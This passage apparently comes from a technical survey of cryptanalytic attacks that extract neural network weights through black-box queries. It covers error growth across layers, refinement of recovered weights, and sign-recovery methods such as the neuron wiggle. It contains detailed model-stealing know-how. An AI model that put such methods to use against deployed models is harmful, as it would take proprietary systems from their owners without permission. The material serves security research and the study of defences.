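The attacker locates a kink by measuring the slope on each side and calculating where the tangents meet. Near $(4,0)$ in the small 2-3-2-1 network, the slopes along the line $x_2=0$ are $-2$ and $0$. If the attacker measures the slope at $x_1=3$ as $-2.001$, the tangents meet at about $3.9995$ instead of $4$. If the neuron had a hundred times less influence on the output, the slopes would be $-0.02$ and $0$, and the same error of $0.001$ would put the kink at about $3.952$, nearly a hundred times further from its true position. Liu and colleagues attribute the worst location errors to such flat regions, where the slope hardly changes at the kink.

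A misplaced kink distorts the second differences that the attacker measures there. Let $v$ be the neuron's value before the ReLU at the point the attacker uses. It should be zero. If $v$ is positive and the step $\epsilon$ is long enough to carry the neuron across zero, the neuron contributes $v+\epsilon|a|$ on one side and nothing on the other, where $a=A^{(i)}_k\cdot\Gamma_x^{(i-1)}\Delta$ as before. Subtracting twice the middle value leaves $\epsilon|a|-v$. A negative $v$ gives the same result with $|v|$, so in both cases

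$$\partial^2_\Delta f(x)=c\left(|a|-\frac{|v|}{\epsilon}\right).$$

Every second difference shrinks by the same amount, which changes the ratios between them. At $(4.01,0)$, $v$ is $-0.02$. With a step of 0.1, the second differences along the two diagonals are 1.8 and 5.8 instead of 2 and 6, and the second weight comes out as $-1.9$ times the first instead of $-2$ times. With a step of 0.02, the second differences are 1 and 5, and the second weight comes out as $-1.5$ times the first.

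Short steps also magnify rounding errors. The network rounds each answer to the nearest number its format can hold, and the attacker then divides the rounding error by $\epsilon$. For an output near 3, rounding the answers to 64 bits can change the sum in the second difference by almost $10^{-15}$. After the division, this becomes an error of about $10^{-14}$ for a step of 0.1 and about $10^{-9}$ for a step of one millionth. With 32-bit answers, the corresponding errors are about $5\times10^{-6}$ and 0.5, and the larger one is a quarter of the value of 2 that the attacker is trying to measure. Rounding inside the network adds to these errors.

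A ReLU network has no curvature between kinks, so the best step is the longest one that reaches no other kink. If the function were curved, a long step would add an error of its own, and the attacker would have to balance it against the error from a short step. A slightly longer step than the best one brings a second neuron into the measurement and can ruin it. Each additional neuron cuts the input space into smaller pieces, so larger networks require shorter steps. The original attack uses such small steps that rounding the outputs to multiples of $2^{-31}$ was enough to break it in Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja's *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*.

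### How a linear system magnifies them

The attacker puts these measurements into a linear system $Hw=y$. The coefficients in $H$ come from the layers already recovered, and the right side $y$ comes from the queries. Suppose that $H$ is off by $\delta H$ and $y$ by $\delta y$. For a square system with a unique solution, a standard result in numerical linear algebra limits the error $\delta w$ in the weights:

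$$\frac{\|\delta w\|}{\|w\|}\;\le\;\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa\,\|\delta H\|/\|H\|}\left(\frac{\|\delta H\|}{\|H\|}+\frac{\|\delta y\|}{\|y\|}\right).$$

The condition number $\kappa$ is the largest singular value of $H$ divided by the smallest. The result holds if $\kappa\,\|\delta H\|/\|H\| < 1$. When the errors are very small, the fraction in front is close to $\kappa$, so the system magnifies relative errors by at most about $\kappa$.

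At $(4,0)$ the equations were $w_1+w_2=1$ and $w_1-w_2=-3$. Their coefficient matrix has a condition number of 1, the lowest possible, so an error of 0.01 in one coefficient changed each weight by only about 0.01.

If the second equation were $w_1+1.04\,w_2=1.08$, the solution would still be $(-1,2)$, but the two equations would be nearly the same and the condition number would be about 102. Changing the right side from 1.08 to 1.081 would then move the solution to $(-1.025,2.025)$, so an error of 0.001 would change both $w_1$ and $w_2$ by 0.025. The relative error would grow by a factor of about 23, well below the upper bound of about 102.

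### From one layer to the next

Let $e_i$ be the relative error in the recovered weights of layer $i$, and let $u$ be the error that fresh measurements and rounding add at each layer. The coefficients for layer $i$ inherit the error of layer $i-1$, so the bound suggests the recursion

$$e_i\approx\kappa\,(e_{i-1}+u).$$

If the attacker starts with an error of $10^{-12}$ and $\kappa$ is 100 at every layer, the error reaches $10^{-2}$ after five layers, even if $u$ is negligible.

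| Layers after the start | $\kappa=10$ | $\kappa=100$ | $\kappa=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-11}$ | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-9}$ |
| 3 | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-3}$ |
| 4 | $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-4}$ | 1 |
| 5 | $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-2}$ | no correct digits |

The 2020 attack matches two partial signatures only if their entries agree to within $10^{-5}$. With $\kappa=100$, the error passes that limit after four layers. The attack would then fail because signatures of the same neuron no longer match, even though their weights are still correct to about four digits. Liu and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem, in which points with imprecise signatures drop out of the components, so the attacker has to collect more points and make many more comparisons.

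In this model each layer loses a fixed number of digits, two if $\kappa$ is 100, so the precision the attacker needs grows in proportion to depth. This is consistent with Canales-Martínez and colleagues, who expected that the number of bits should grow only polynomially with the size of the network. They found 64-bit arithmetic sufficient for their CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers, but warned that considerably deeper networks might need more because rounding errors accumulate. Because they supplied the signatures, their experiment did not test how errors build up. An attacker can always calculate with more digits, but this doesn't make the network's outputs more precise.

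Applying the recursion $n$ times gives

$$e_n\approx\kappa^n e_0+u\,(\kappa+\kappa^2+\dots+\kappa^n).$$

If the attacker measures ten times more precisely, $e_0$ and $u$ both fall by a factor of ten, and so does the final error, regardless of depth. Lowering $\kappa$ from 100 to 10 helps far more, because it reduces the first term by a factor of ten at every layer, or 100,000 over five layers.

The recursion is a worst-case model. An error grows by the full factor $\kappa$ only if it lies in the direction that the system magnifies most, which is unlikely to happen at every layer. The condition number also varies between critical points, and an attacker with several points for a neuron can discard the unreliable ones or take a median.

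A small error in a recovered layer can cause a large error in the coefficients for the next layer if it makes the attacker misjudge whether a neuron is active, which the model above does not account for. Take the critical point $(1.003,-0.999)$ in the small network, where the second first-layer neuron has the value 0.002 and is just active. If the attacker has recovered that neuron's bias as $-2.01$ instead of $-2$, they calculate $-0.008$ and treat the neuron as inactive. Its column in the local linear map becomes zero, and the two equations become $w_1=1$ and $w_1=-3$, which cannot both hold. Small errors like this can only cause the problem at points near a boundary, but a wrongly recovered sign causes it almost everywhere, however precise the weights are.

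### How fast errors grow in experiments

The 2020 experiments give only a rough idea of how errors grow from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues report a largest weight error of $2^{-39.7}$, or about $10^{-12}$, for the 80-40-20-1 network, which has two hidden layers. For the 40-20-10-10-1 network, which has three, the largest error was $2^{-27.1}$, or about $7\times10^{-9}$. But the two networks with a single hidden layer and 784 inputs had errors of $2^{-30.2}$ and $2^{-29.4}$, larger than those of any network with two hidden layers, so depth can't be the only influence. One figure per network also doesn't show in which layer the error arose.

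Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, measured the error layer by layer. One of their targets was a shortened version of MobileNetv1, a convolutional image classifier. The attackers had help from a side channel, the electromagnetic emissions of the device running the network, which let them treat parts of the network separately. They still recovered weights by solving linear systems, and the largest weight error grew steeply between the first layer and the last hidden one:

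| Data | First layer | Last hidden layer | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | $2^{-18.9}$ (about $2\times10^{-6}$) | $2^{-4.3}$ (about 0.05) | about 25,000-fold |
| Higher precision | $2^{-46.6}$ (about $9\times10^{-15}$) | $2^{-15.3}$ (about $2.5\times10^{-5}$) | about 2.6-billion-fold |

The extra precision made the largest error about 200 million times smaller in the first layer, but only about 2,000 times smaller by the last hidden layer. If each layer multiplied errors by a fixed condition number, the errors in both runs would have grown by the same factor, and the ratio between them would have stayed the same.

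One possible explanation is that the error in the 32-bit run could not grow much more, because at 0.05 it may already be comparable to many of the weights. Each figure is also the maximum error in its layer, so a single poorly determined weight can set it. The figures support the view that errors accumulate with depth, but they don't give a reliable growth rate per layer, let alone one for fully connected networks attacked through their outputs.

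A copy with weight errors of this kind can still work as a classifier. Coqueret and colleagues report that their extracted MobileNetv1 predicted the same class as the original for 88.4 percent of samples. An attacker who only wants a working classifier can stop there, but recovering the weights of another layer requires using the imprecise ones as coefficients.

### Why some errors fade

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* describes attacks in which errors do less damage. The attacker infers weights from simulated recordings of a device's power consumption rather than by looking for kinks. Because the device rounds every intermediate sum, several candidate weights can produce exactly the same result, so even an attacker with noise-free recordings often can't tell which is correct. Networks rebuilt from these approximate weights still classified images well, which the paper links to limits on how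 errors spread through the network.

A ReLU removes some errors. If a neuron's value is $-3$ and an error changes it to $-2.9$, the output is zero either way. Rounding in low-precision arithmetic can also remove an error. In 16-bit arithmetic, the numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.0078 apart, so a sum near 8 that is wrong by 0.001 usually rounds to the same number as the correct sum. About one time in eight, however, the two sums fall on either side of a rounding boundary and the error grows to 0.0078, so rounding leaves the average error about the same.

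These effects don't contradict the condition-number bound, because they arise in the forward calculation, from slightly wrong weights to the network's output. If a layer shrinks some component of its input a hundredfold, it shrinks any error in that component by the same amount. The signature attack works backwards from outputs to weights, so it has to undo the shrinking, which magnifies measurement errors a hundredfold. A network can therefore produce nearly correct outputs with approximate weights even when its exact weights are hard to recover.

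Even the power-analysis attacker, who only wanted a copy as accurate as the original, needed many more traces for deeper networks. An eight-layer convolutional network took 5,000 traces, and VGG-11, a classifier with 11 layers, took 20,000. For ResNet-18, which the study counts as having 21 layers, 200,000 traces were not enough.

### Solving each neuron again

The most effective remedy dates from 2020. Once the attacker knows which critical points belong to a neuron, they can discard the weights obtained from second differences and calculate them again from the positions of the points alone. Each critical point $x_j$ satisfies the equation that the attacker already used to find the bias. With $h_j=F^{(i-1)}(x_j)$ for the outputs of the previous layer, it reads

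$$A^{(i)}_k\cdot h_j+b^{(i)}_k=0.$$

If the previous layer has $d_{i-1}$ neurons, a neuron in layer $i$ has $d_{i-1}$ weights and one bias to find. Their overall scale is arbitrary, so $d_{i-1}$ independent equations are enough.

Three points determine the first neuron in the second layer of the small network. At $(4,0)$, $(10,3)$ and $(-\tfrac{10}{3},4)$, the first layer outputs $(5,2,0)$, $(14,5,6)$ and $(\tfrac53,0,\tfrac43)$. With $b$ for the bias, the equations are

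$$5w_1+2w_2+b=0,\qquad 14w_1+5w_2+6w_3+b=0,\qquad \tfrac53w_1+\tfrac43w_3+b=0.$$

Setting $w_1=2$ gives $w_2=-4$, $w_3=-1$ and $b=-2$, the neuron's true row and bias. The point $(10,3)$ contributes a useful equation, although its second differences alone left a line of possible weights.

This calculation uses no second differences, so it avoids dividing by a tiny step. Its precision depends on how accurately the attacker has located the kinks and recovered the previous layers. Errors in those layers still enter the coefficients through the values $h_j$, which come from the attacker's own copy. The attacker cannot start with this method, because equations from different neurons would spoil the system. Liu and colleagues point out that the attacker therefore applies this refinement only after using less precise numbers to sort and merge the points.

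The refinement is slow because it requires finding enough points for every neuron. Foerster and colleagues excluded this step from their timings, though it took up to 33 times as long as signature recovery and 17 times as long as sign recovery. Their targeted search often had difficulty finding additional points, and their changes to improve it introduced many new settings. According to Liu and colleagues, Foerster and colleagues recommended leaving the refinement out but acknowledged that precision remained a concern for an end-to-end attack.

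Liu and colleagues avoid the extra search by collecting many more critical points at the start. For most layers they collect 3,000, which they first use to filter out later layers. They then reuse the points that belong to the target layer for the refinement. In a network with eight neurons per layer, the refinement needs at least eight points per neuron, or 64 in all, so they have plenty and the step takes only a small part of the total time.

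Wide layers need far more points. At width 256, each of the 256 neurons needs at least 256 points, for a total of 65,536. Liu and colleagues found roughly 11,700 fourth-layer points in their wide network, or about 46 per neuron. Reusing the pool would therefore not have been enough to refine complete rows there. An attacker would have needed between five and six times as many points, even with an equal share for every neuron.

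### Rescaling the columns

Refinement only helps once a layer has been recovered, so Liu and colleagues also changed how the attack solves the equations for each critical point. This change addresses the unknown scale of each recovered neuron. One neuron in the previous layer may come out at a hundred times its original size and another at half, and these factors multiply the corresponding columns of the system of equations.

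Suppose the attacker has recovered the second first-layer neuron of the small network at a hundredth of its true size. At $(4,0)$ the equations become

$$w_1+0.01\,w_2=1,\qquad w_1-0.01\,w_2=-3,$$

with the solution $(-1,200)$. The condition number has risen from 1 to 100, although the attacker has learned exactly the same facts about the network. Multiplying the second column by 100 restores the original equations and their solution, $(-1,2)$. The attacker then multiplies the second weight by 100 to match the scale of their copy.

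Liu and colleagues do this for every column, choosing factors that bring all entries into the range from $-1$ to $1$. In an example from their appendix, the neurons' scale factors range from 0.56 to 161.71, a ratio of nearly 290. In the third layer of their MNIST network with eight neurons per layer, the normalisation made partial signatures about ten times more precise. The share of critical points that merged into components rose from 88.9 to 96.2 percent, so about two thirds of the points previously left out could now be used.

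Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to better column scaling, since badly scaled columns amplify errors in the recovered weights. That can't be the whole explanation, because rescaling doesn't change the solution when it is unique. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of column factors. The attacker solves $(HD)z=y$ and returns $w=Dz$, which also satisfies $Hw=y$. If that system has only one solution, $w$ is the same with or without rescaling, including any mistakes caused by errors in $H$ or $y$.

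The improvement from normalisation is more likely to come from its effect on the solver. A solver's own rounding errors matter less when the system is well scaled. Solvers also treat very small singular values as zero, so columns with uneven scales can make a valid equation look redundant. Normalisation takes little computation and is worth doing for these reasons, but it doesn't repair errors from earlier layers.

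### Avoiding flat regions

Liu and colleagues also select the critical points for the final refinement more carefully. When the attacker calculates a kink's position from two tangents, a smaller angle between the tangents makes the position less reliable. Liu and colleagues therefore leave out the points where the slope barely changes and solve the system with the rest.

They report that this made the weights about three times more precise in the crucial first layer. It is not entirely clear which network they mean, because they write that flat points matter little at width 8 and more in wider networks, but their example, Model II, has a width of 8.

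A threefold gain is only about half a decimal digit, but it is still useful in the first layer because errors made there carry into every later layer. However, leaving out flat points also leaves fewer equations, and a neuron with little influence on the output may have few kinks that are not flat.

### Using every output

All these methods can work with a single output number. Many classifiers return one number per class, and Abad and colleagues use the extra outputs to reduce measurement error without making more queries.

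The slope matrices on the two sides of a kink differ by a column vector times a row vector, $cr^{\top}$, where $c$ describes how strongly the neuron affects each output. The attacker measures $S=cr^{\top}+E$, where $E$ is the error, so the measured rows are no longer exact multiples of $r^{\top}$.

Abad and colleagues find the common direction with a singular value decomposition, which splits $S$ into rank-one parts ordered by size. The largest part is the rank-one matrix closest to $S$, and its row vector gives the estimate of $r$.

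For example, if the true direction is $(3,4)$ and the neuron affects the second output twice as strongly as the first, the rows should be $(3,4)$ and $(6,8)$. An attacker might instead measure $(3.1,4)$ and $(6,8.1)$. The correct ratio of the second entry to the first is 1.333, but the first output alone gives 1.290 and the second gives 1.350. The decomposition gives 1.338, which is closer than either because it combines both rows and gives more weight to the one with the stronger signal.

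If the errors are independent and similar in size, the error in the estimate is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{c_1^2+c_2^2+\dots+c_m^2}}$$

for $m$ outputs. With ten outputs that respond equally strongly, the attacker gains a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3, over using any one of them. The gain can be much larger if the single output would have been one that the neuron hardly affects. A network with only one output, such as most of those in the 2020 experiments, offers no gain at all.

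Abad and colleagues also scale a signature to length 1, whereas earlier attacks often divide the whole row by its first entry. If that entry is 0.001 and the attacker measures 0.00101, dividing by the measured value changes every other entry by about 1 percent. Scaling to length 1 avoids this problem.

They compared their estimator with a single-output version of the 2020 method in 64-, 32- and 16-bit arithmetic. Their estimator recovered parameters better under finite precision, most clearly at 32 bits. This pattern is plausible because 64-bit measurements are already very precise, while 16-bit errors are too large for a modest improvement to offset. For an output near 3, rounding to 16 bits can change a second difference by about 0.04, even with a step of 0.1. A third of that error is still far above the original matching rule's tolerance of $10^{-5}$.

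Abad and colleagues tried two further refinements that use more queries. One measures each slope over the longest interval that stays within a single flat piece. The other starts with an estimate of the neuron's weights and corrects it by probing along both sides of the kink. Both depend on a test of whether a point still lies in the same piece.

That test is the refinements' main weakness. It has to allow for rounding, and 16-bit numbers near 3 are about 0.002 apart, so a second kink that changes the output by less than about 0.001 can go unnoticed. The attacker then measures across that kink and gets an average of two different slopes. The longer interval reduces rounding error, but this averaging introduces a larger error, so at low precision the refinements can make the estimate worse.

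The column vector $c$ also contains information that attacks on a single output miss. If the switching neuron is in the last hidden layer, $c$ is proportional to that neuron's column of output weights. Abad and colleagues note that this doesn't directly strengthen an end-to-end attack, and the attacker can already find the output layer easily.

For a neuron in an earlier layer, the decomposition gives a better estimate of $r^{\top}=A^{(i)}_k\Gamma_x^{(i-1)}$. To obtain the weights $A^{(i)}_k$, the attacker must still solve a system with their own copy of $\Gamma_x^{(i-1)}$. All the outputs share that matrix, so combining them reduces the new measurement error $u$ but does not change the inherited error $e_{i-1}$ or the condition number $\kappa$.

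## Why does one wrong sign stop the attack, and how are signs found when rank is missing?

Combining outputs and rescaling columns make the recovered weights more precise, but they don't help if the attacker has a neuron's sign wrong. Take the first two neurons in the first layer of the small 2-3-2-1 network, $h_1=\sigma(x_1+x_2+1)$ and $h_2=\sigma(x_1-x_2-2)$. Suppose the attacker has recovered $h_2$ exactly, except that its weights and bias all have the opposite sign. The copy computes $\sigma(-x_1+x_2+2)$, which is active where the true neuron is inactive, and vice versa.

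The attacker now tries to recover the first neuron of the second layer, whose true row is $(2,-4,-1)$. This neuron has critical points at $(4,0)$ and $(0,0)$, and the third neuron of the first layer is inactive at both.

| Critical point | True rows of $\Gamma$ | Attacker's rows of $\Gamma$ | Attacker's equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(4,0)$ | $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ | $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ | $w_1=1$, $w_1=-3$ |
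| $(0,0)$ | $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ | $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$ | $w_1-w_2=1$, $w_1+w_2=1$ |

At $(4,0)$ the equations contradict each other. At $(0,0)$ they have the solution $(1,0)$, which fits the measurements exactly but gives zero weight to a neuron whose true weight, $-4$, is the largest in magnitude in the row. In both cases a whole row of the local linear map is wrong.

The next layer can't absorb this error as it would a wrong scale factor, because for any number $t$,

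$$\sigma(-t)=\sigma(t)-t.$$

The reversed neuron's output is therefore off by $t$, here $x_1-x_2-2$, at every input. The next layer would need $t$ itself to correct this error, but it receives only the outputs of the ReLUs.

Foerster and colleagues report that a single wrong sign makes signature recovery fail in the following layers. A copy with one wrong sign can still be a usable classifier, though. In a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, they reversed signs that were hard to determine. With one sign reversed, the copy matched the original's predictions on about 94.5 percent of test images. With five reversed, it matched on between 55 and 68 percent, and with 28, on about 27 percent.

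### Solving for a whole layer at once

The first method from Canales-Martínez and colleagues, SOE (system of equations), identifies which neurons in the target layer are inactive at some input $x$. This determines every sign in the layer, because the attacker can compute each neuron's value at $x$ up to its sign, and that value is negative if the neuron is inactive and positive if it is active.

Let $c_j$ be the change in the network's output when neuron $j$'s value before the ReLU rises by one unit. If the neuron is inactive at $x$, then $c_j=0$. For a small step $\Delta$,

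$$f(x+\Delta)-f(x)=c\cdot\big(\hat A^{(i)}\Gamma_x^{(i-1)}\Delta\big),$$

where $\hat A^{(i)}$ contains the recovered rows. The attacker measures the left side, computes the vector in brackets and solves for $c$. If a recovered row has the wrong scale or sign, this only rescales $c_j$, so a zero stays zero.

In the small network, suppose the attacker has recovered the second layer's rows as $(-1,2,\tfrac12)$ with bias $1$ and $(-3,4,5)$ with bias $-3$. The first row has the wrong sign, but the attacker doesn't know this. At $(3,0)$ the output has slope $-2$ along the first axis and $6$ along the second. The equations are

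$$c_1+c_2=-2,\qquad -3c_1-7c_2=6,$$

with the solution $c_1=-2$ and $c_2=0$. The first neuron is therefore active and the second inactive. The recovered rows give the values $-1$ and $-11$ at this point, so the attacker has to reverse the first row and keep the second.

A layer with $d_i$ neurons has $d_i$ unknown coefficients, so the rank of $\Gamma_x^{(i-1)}$ must be at least $d_i$. The first two hidden layers usually meet this condition if the network doesn't get wider, because the attacker can find an input at which every first-layer neuron is active. Canales-Martínez and colleagues recovered all 256 signs in each of these layers of their CIFAR-10 network with 257 queries and about 16 seconds of computation. The third layer also had 256 unknowns, but the average rank there was only 80, and in the deepest layers it was 68. The method needs each later layer to be about half as wide as the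 one before.

A separate algebraic method finds the signs in the last hidden layer. No later layer has a ReLU, so each neuron's output has the same weight in the network's output at every input, and the attacker can read that weight from a second difference. At any input, a neuron with value $t$ outputs either $\sigma(t)$ or $\sigma(-t)$, depending on the neuron's sign. Each query gives a linear equation for these choices. Because the attacker can combine queries from anywhere in the input space, low rank at a single point doesn't matter.

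### Testing one neuron at a time

For the layers in between, Canales-Martínez and colleagues use their majority-vote method, the neuron wiggle. The attacker starts at a critical point $x^*$ of the neuron, and the best step $\Delta$ changes the previous layer's outputs in parallel to the neuron's own row of weights. If the attacker can't produce that change exactly, they project the row onto the changes that $\Gamma_{x^*}^{(i-1)}$ allows. The attacker then compares

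$$R=|f(x^*+\Delta)-f(x^*)|\quad\text{and}\quad L=|f(x^*-\Delta)-f(x^*)|.$$

If the recovered sign is right, the neuron is active after the forward step, so $R$ should be larger there than after the backward step. At $(4,0)$ in the small network, the recovered row $(-1,2,\cdot)$ gives the step $\Delta=(0.05,-0.15)$. The output stays at 3 after the forward step but rises to 4 after the backward step, so the attacker reverses the row's sign.

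This case is easy because the layer's other neuron is inactive. Usually the step also changes other active neurons. Let $s$ be the target neuron's contribution to the change in output on its active side, and $N$ the combined contribution of the others. The output changes by $|s+N|$ on the active side and by $|N|$ on the inactive side. If $s=3$ and $N=-2$, these changes are 1 and 2, so the inactive side shows the larger change and the attacker picks it by mistake. When $s$ and $N$ have opposite signs, the test is right only if $|s|>2|N|$.

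Voting helps because different later neurons are active at different critical points, so the contributions vary. The confidence is the share of votes for the majority sign, from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous result. Votes are more reliable when the network has several outputs, because the attacker can compare the changes in all of them together.

Missing rank weakens this method gradually. By the paper's rough estimate for random weights, if the attacker controls $d$ of $n$ dimensions, the target neuron's response is multiplied by $\sqrt{d/n}$, while the other neurons' combined response stays about the same. With rank 68 at width 256, the target's response would be about half as strong as with full control, and a majority vote can still work.

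They also expected the method to work better in wider layers, because two random rows of weights are closer to perpendicular there. Their own estimate weakens that argument, because although each of the other neurons responds more weakly in a wider layer, there are more of them, and their combined response doesn't shrink.

### Why more votes don't always help

In the seventh layer of the CIFAR-10 network, many neurons had unanimous or nearly unanimous votes. But one neuron got the wrong sign by 105 votes to 95, and another by 113 to 87. Canales-Martínez and colleagues expected that testing more critical points would correct such mistakes.

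Foerster and colleagues found that adding more votes often doesn't work. In their networks, confidence settled after about 10 critical points, and the number of correct signs hardly rose after 15 to 25. More votes give a better estimate of how often the test is right for a neuron, but they don't make the test more accurate. If the test picks the wrong side at 55 percent of a neuron's critical points, the majority of a thousand votes will probably give the wrong sign.

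They trace the problem to neurons whose weights are close to those of others in the same layer, because a step that changes one of them also changes its neighbours. To test this, they altered the weights of two hard neurons in an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 32 neurons. The wiggle gave the correct sign with high confidence when they moved a neuron away from its neighbours, but the wrong sign, also with high confidence, when they moved it closer.

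High confidence therefore doesn't guarantee a correct sign, although it is a useful guide in ordinary networks. Correctly recovered neurons typically had a confidence above 0.75, while the wrong ones averaged 0.64. Imprecise weights were much less of a problem for the wiggle. When Foerster and colleagues rounded the recovered weights to 32 or even 16 bits, the wiggle recovered the signs just as accurately, as long as the target network still computed in 64 bits.

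One proposal is to try every combination of signs for the uncertain neurons and attempt to recover the next layer with each one. Five uncertain neurons require 32 attempts, and each additional neuron doubles the number. A wrong combination produces wrong signatures, which lead to false critical points. When the attacker moves the input slightly around such a point, the output changes equally on both sides because no neuron switches. The attacker can abandon the combination after 10 to 20 failures in a row, which take about 100 queries.

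This search takes time exponential in the number of uncertain neurons, and each attempt includes signature recovery, the slowest part of the attack. The search also assumes that correct signs lead to correct signatures in the next layer. In deep layers, rank deficiency and noise components can make those signatures wrong even when the signs are right, so a failed attempt doesn't prove that a sign was wrong.

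### Removing the neurons that are surely inactive

Liu and colleagues avoid the search by using the wiggle's most reliable results to complete the system of equations. If the attacker is confident of a neuron's sign and the neuron is inactive at $x$, its coefficient is zero and the attacker can remove it from the unknowns. The attacker removes inactive neurons one by one, starting with those whose signs are most certain, until the rank is high enough to solve for the rest. The attacker can't remove active neurons because their coefficients are unknown.

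At $(1,0)$ in the small network, only one first-layer neuron is active. Both axes give the same equation for the second layer,

$$-c_1-3c_2=2,$$

which has many solutions. Suppose the wiggle has confirmed the second neuron's recovered sign with high confidence. Its value at this point is $-9$, so it is inactive and $c_2=0$. The equation then gives $c_1=-2$, so the first neuron is active. Its recovered row gives the value $-1$, so the attacker has to reverse it.

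The result depends on removing the right neuron. If the wiggle had wrongly confirmed the first neuron's recovered sign, the attacker would have set $c_1=0$ and found $c_2=-\tfrac23$. The equation would still hold exactly, but the attacker would keep the wrong sign for the first neuron and reverse the correct one for the second. An attacker can guard against this by removing more neurons than necessary and using the remaining equations to check that the removed coefficients are really zero.

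If the system has rank $\rho$, the attacker must remove at least $d_i-\rho$ neurons, and that many must be inactive at $x$. With rank 68 and 256 neurons, at least 188 must be inactive. The attacker can look for such an input without queries by running random inputs through the recovered layers and using the wiggle's signs for the target layer.

In the extreme case, every neuron in the target layer is inactive at $x$, so each neuron's value must be negative and all the signs follow. Liu and colleagues mention this as a shortcut for the rare inputs where it happens. The output is constant around such an input, but an inactive later layer would have the same effect, so a constant output doesn't prove that the target layer is inactive.

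### Adding equations from nearby regions

The attacker can also raise the rank by combining inputs. The unknown vector $c$ depends only on which neurons are active in the target layer and the layers after it, so two inputs that activate the same neurons there share the same $c$, even if their activation patterns differ in earlier layers. Liu and colleagues stack the equations from several such inputs into one system. This is a local version of the idea behind the method for the last hidden layer.

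To find suitable inputs, the attack draws random lines and looks for a long stretch that crosses the surfaces of already recovered neurons but no others. It then explores in random directions around the midpoint of that stretch. The activation patterns of earlier layers change along the way, so the resulting equations cover more directions than those from a single input.

Let $B_j$ be the matrix of coefficients from the $j$-th input and $C$ the matrix obtained by stacking them. The rank of $C$ satisfies

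$$\max_j\operatorname{rank}(B_j)\;\le\;\operatorname{rank}(C)\;\le\;\sum_j\operatorname{rank}(B_j).$$

The lower bound holds because $C$ contains every row of every $B_j$. The rank reaches the upper bound only if the inputs' measurements don't overlap. It also can't exceed $d_i$, the number of columns. In a layer of eight neurons, two inputs of rank 5 therefore give a combined rank between 5 and 8.

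The paper's appendix also gives a formula for the exact rank, based on inclusion–exclusion: add the ranks, subtract the dimensions of all pairwise intersections of the row spaces, add those of the triple intersections, and so on. This is correct for two inputs but can fail for three. Suppose three inputs contribute one row each, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. The lines spanned by these rows meet only at the origin, so every intersection has dimension 0 and the formula gives $1+1+1=3$. The true rank is 2 because the third row is the sum of the other two.

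To count correctly, the attacker has to compare each new input with the span of all the earlier ones. The counting mistake doesn't invalidate the attack, because the attacker knows every entry of $C$ and can compute its rank directly.

Liu and colleagues use two strategies to choose where to build the system. In the extension strategy, they look for regions where stacking adds many equations. This should work best in deep layers, where fewer later neurons can switch and change $c$. In the confidence strategy, they start from the single input that requires the least reliance on doubtful signs, then stack further equations if they can. This should suit the early layers, where the rank is still high.

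### How well the combination works

Liu and colleagues tested sign recovery on two networks, giving the attacker the correct earlier layers each time. The first was their narrow MNIST network, 784-8$^{(8)}$-1. The table gives the number of correct signs out of eight.

| Layer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron wiggle alone | 7 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Combination | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

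With the wiggle alone, an attacker could have continued only after layers 6 and 7. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older methods, because Canales-Martínez and colleagues had algebraic alternatives for layers 2 and 8. But even in layers 3 to 7, for which they designed the wiggle, it got 8 of 40 signs wrong. They had warned that it might not suit narrow layers, and this network also has only one output to compare.

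In layers 4, 5 and 8, stacking raised the rank enough that the combination needed no results from the wiggle. In layers 3, 6 and 7, the lowest confidence among the wiggle results it used was 0.81, 0.75 and 1.0, respectively.

The second test used the CIFAR-10 network of Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 3072-256$^{(8)}$-10. Across layers 2 to 8, the wiggle alone got 15 of 1,792 signs wrong, while both strategies for the combination got every sign right. Liu and colleagues limited the total number of critical points instead of collecting 200 for every neuron, so their run of the wiggle doesn't exactly repeat the original experiment, which had ten errors over all eight layers. The lowest confidence that each method relied on was:

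| Layer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron wiggle alone | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Confidence strategy | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Extension strategy | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

Liu and colleagues describe these results as high-confidence, which overstates the confidence in the middle layers. In layer 6, the extension strategy relied on a vote with a confidence of 0.56, the same as one of the wrong signs in the original experiment. The result was still correct, as most signs are even at low confidence, but a network of this size leaves little room for error. An attacker who runs both strategies and picks the better one for each layer would never have to rely on a confidence below 0.64.

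Sign recovery takes little time but many queries. In the end-to-end attack on the MNIST network, recovering the signs took about four minutes and about 114 million queries, while recovering the signatures took an hour and 43 minutes and 182 million queries. Layers 3, 6 and 7 account for more than 90 percent of the queries for signs. In the layer-by-layer test, stacking alone did not provide enough equations at these layers, so the wiggle probably accounts for most of the queries.

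## How much of a deep network is recovered once the remedies are combined?

Liu and colleagues combined their remedies for signatures, precision and signs, and used a desktop processor to attack three small image classifiers. All three networks have eight hidden layers. Two have 8 neurons in each hidden layer, one trained on CIFAR-10 (3072-8$^{(8)}$-10) and the other on MNIST (784-8$^{(8)}$-1). The third has 16 neurons in each hidden layer and was also trained on MNIST (784-16$^{(8)}$-1). The researchers attacked each network both layer by layer, with the correct earlier layers supplied, and end to end, using only the earlier layers the attack had itself recovered.

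An attacker can't search an infinite input space, so all these results apply to inputs with every coordinate between $-1000$ and $1000$.

### Which weights does a copy need?

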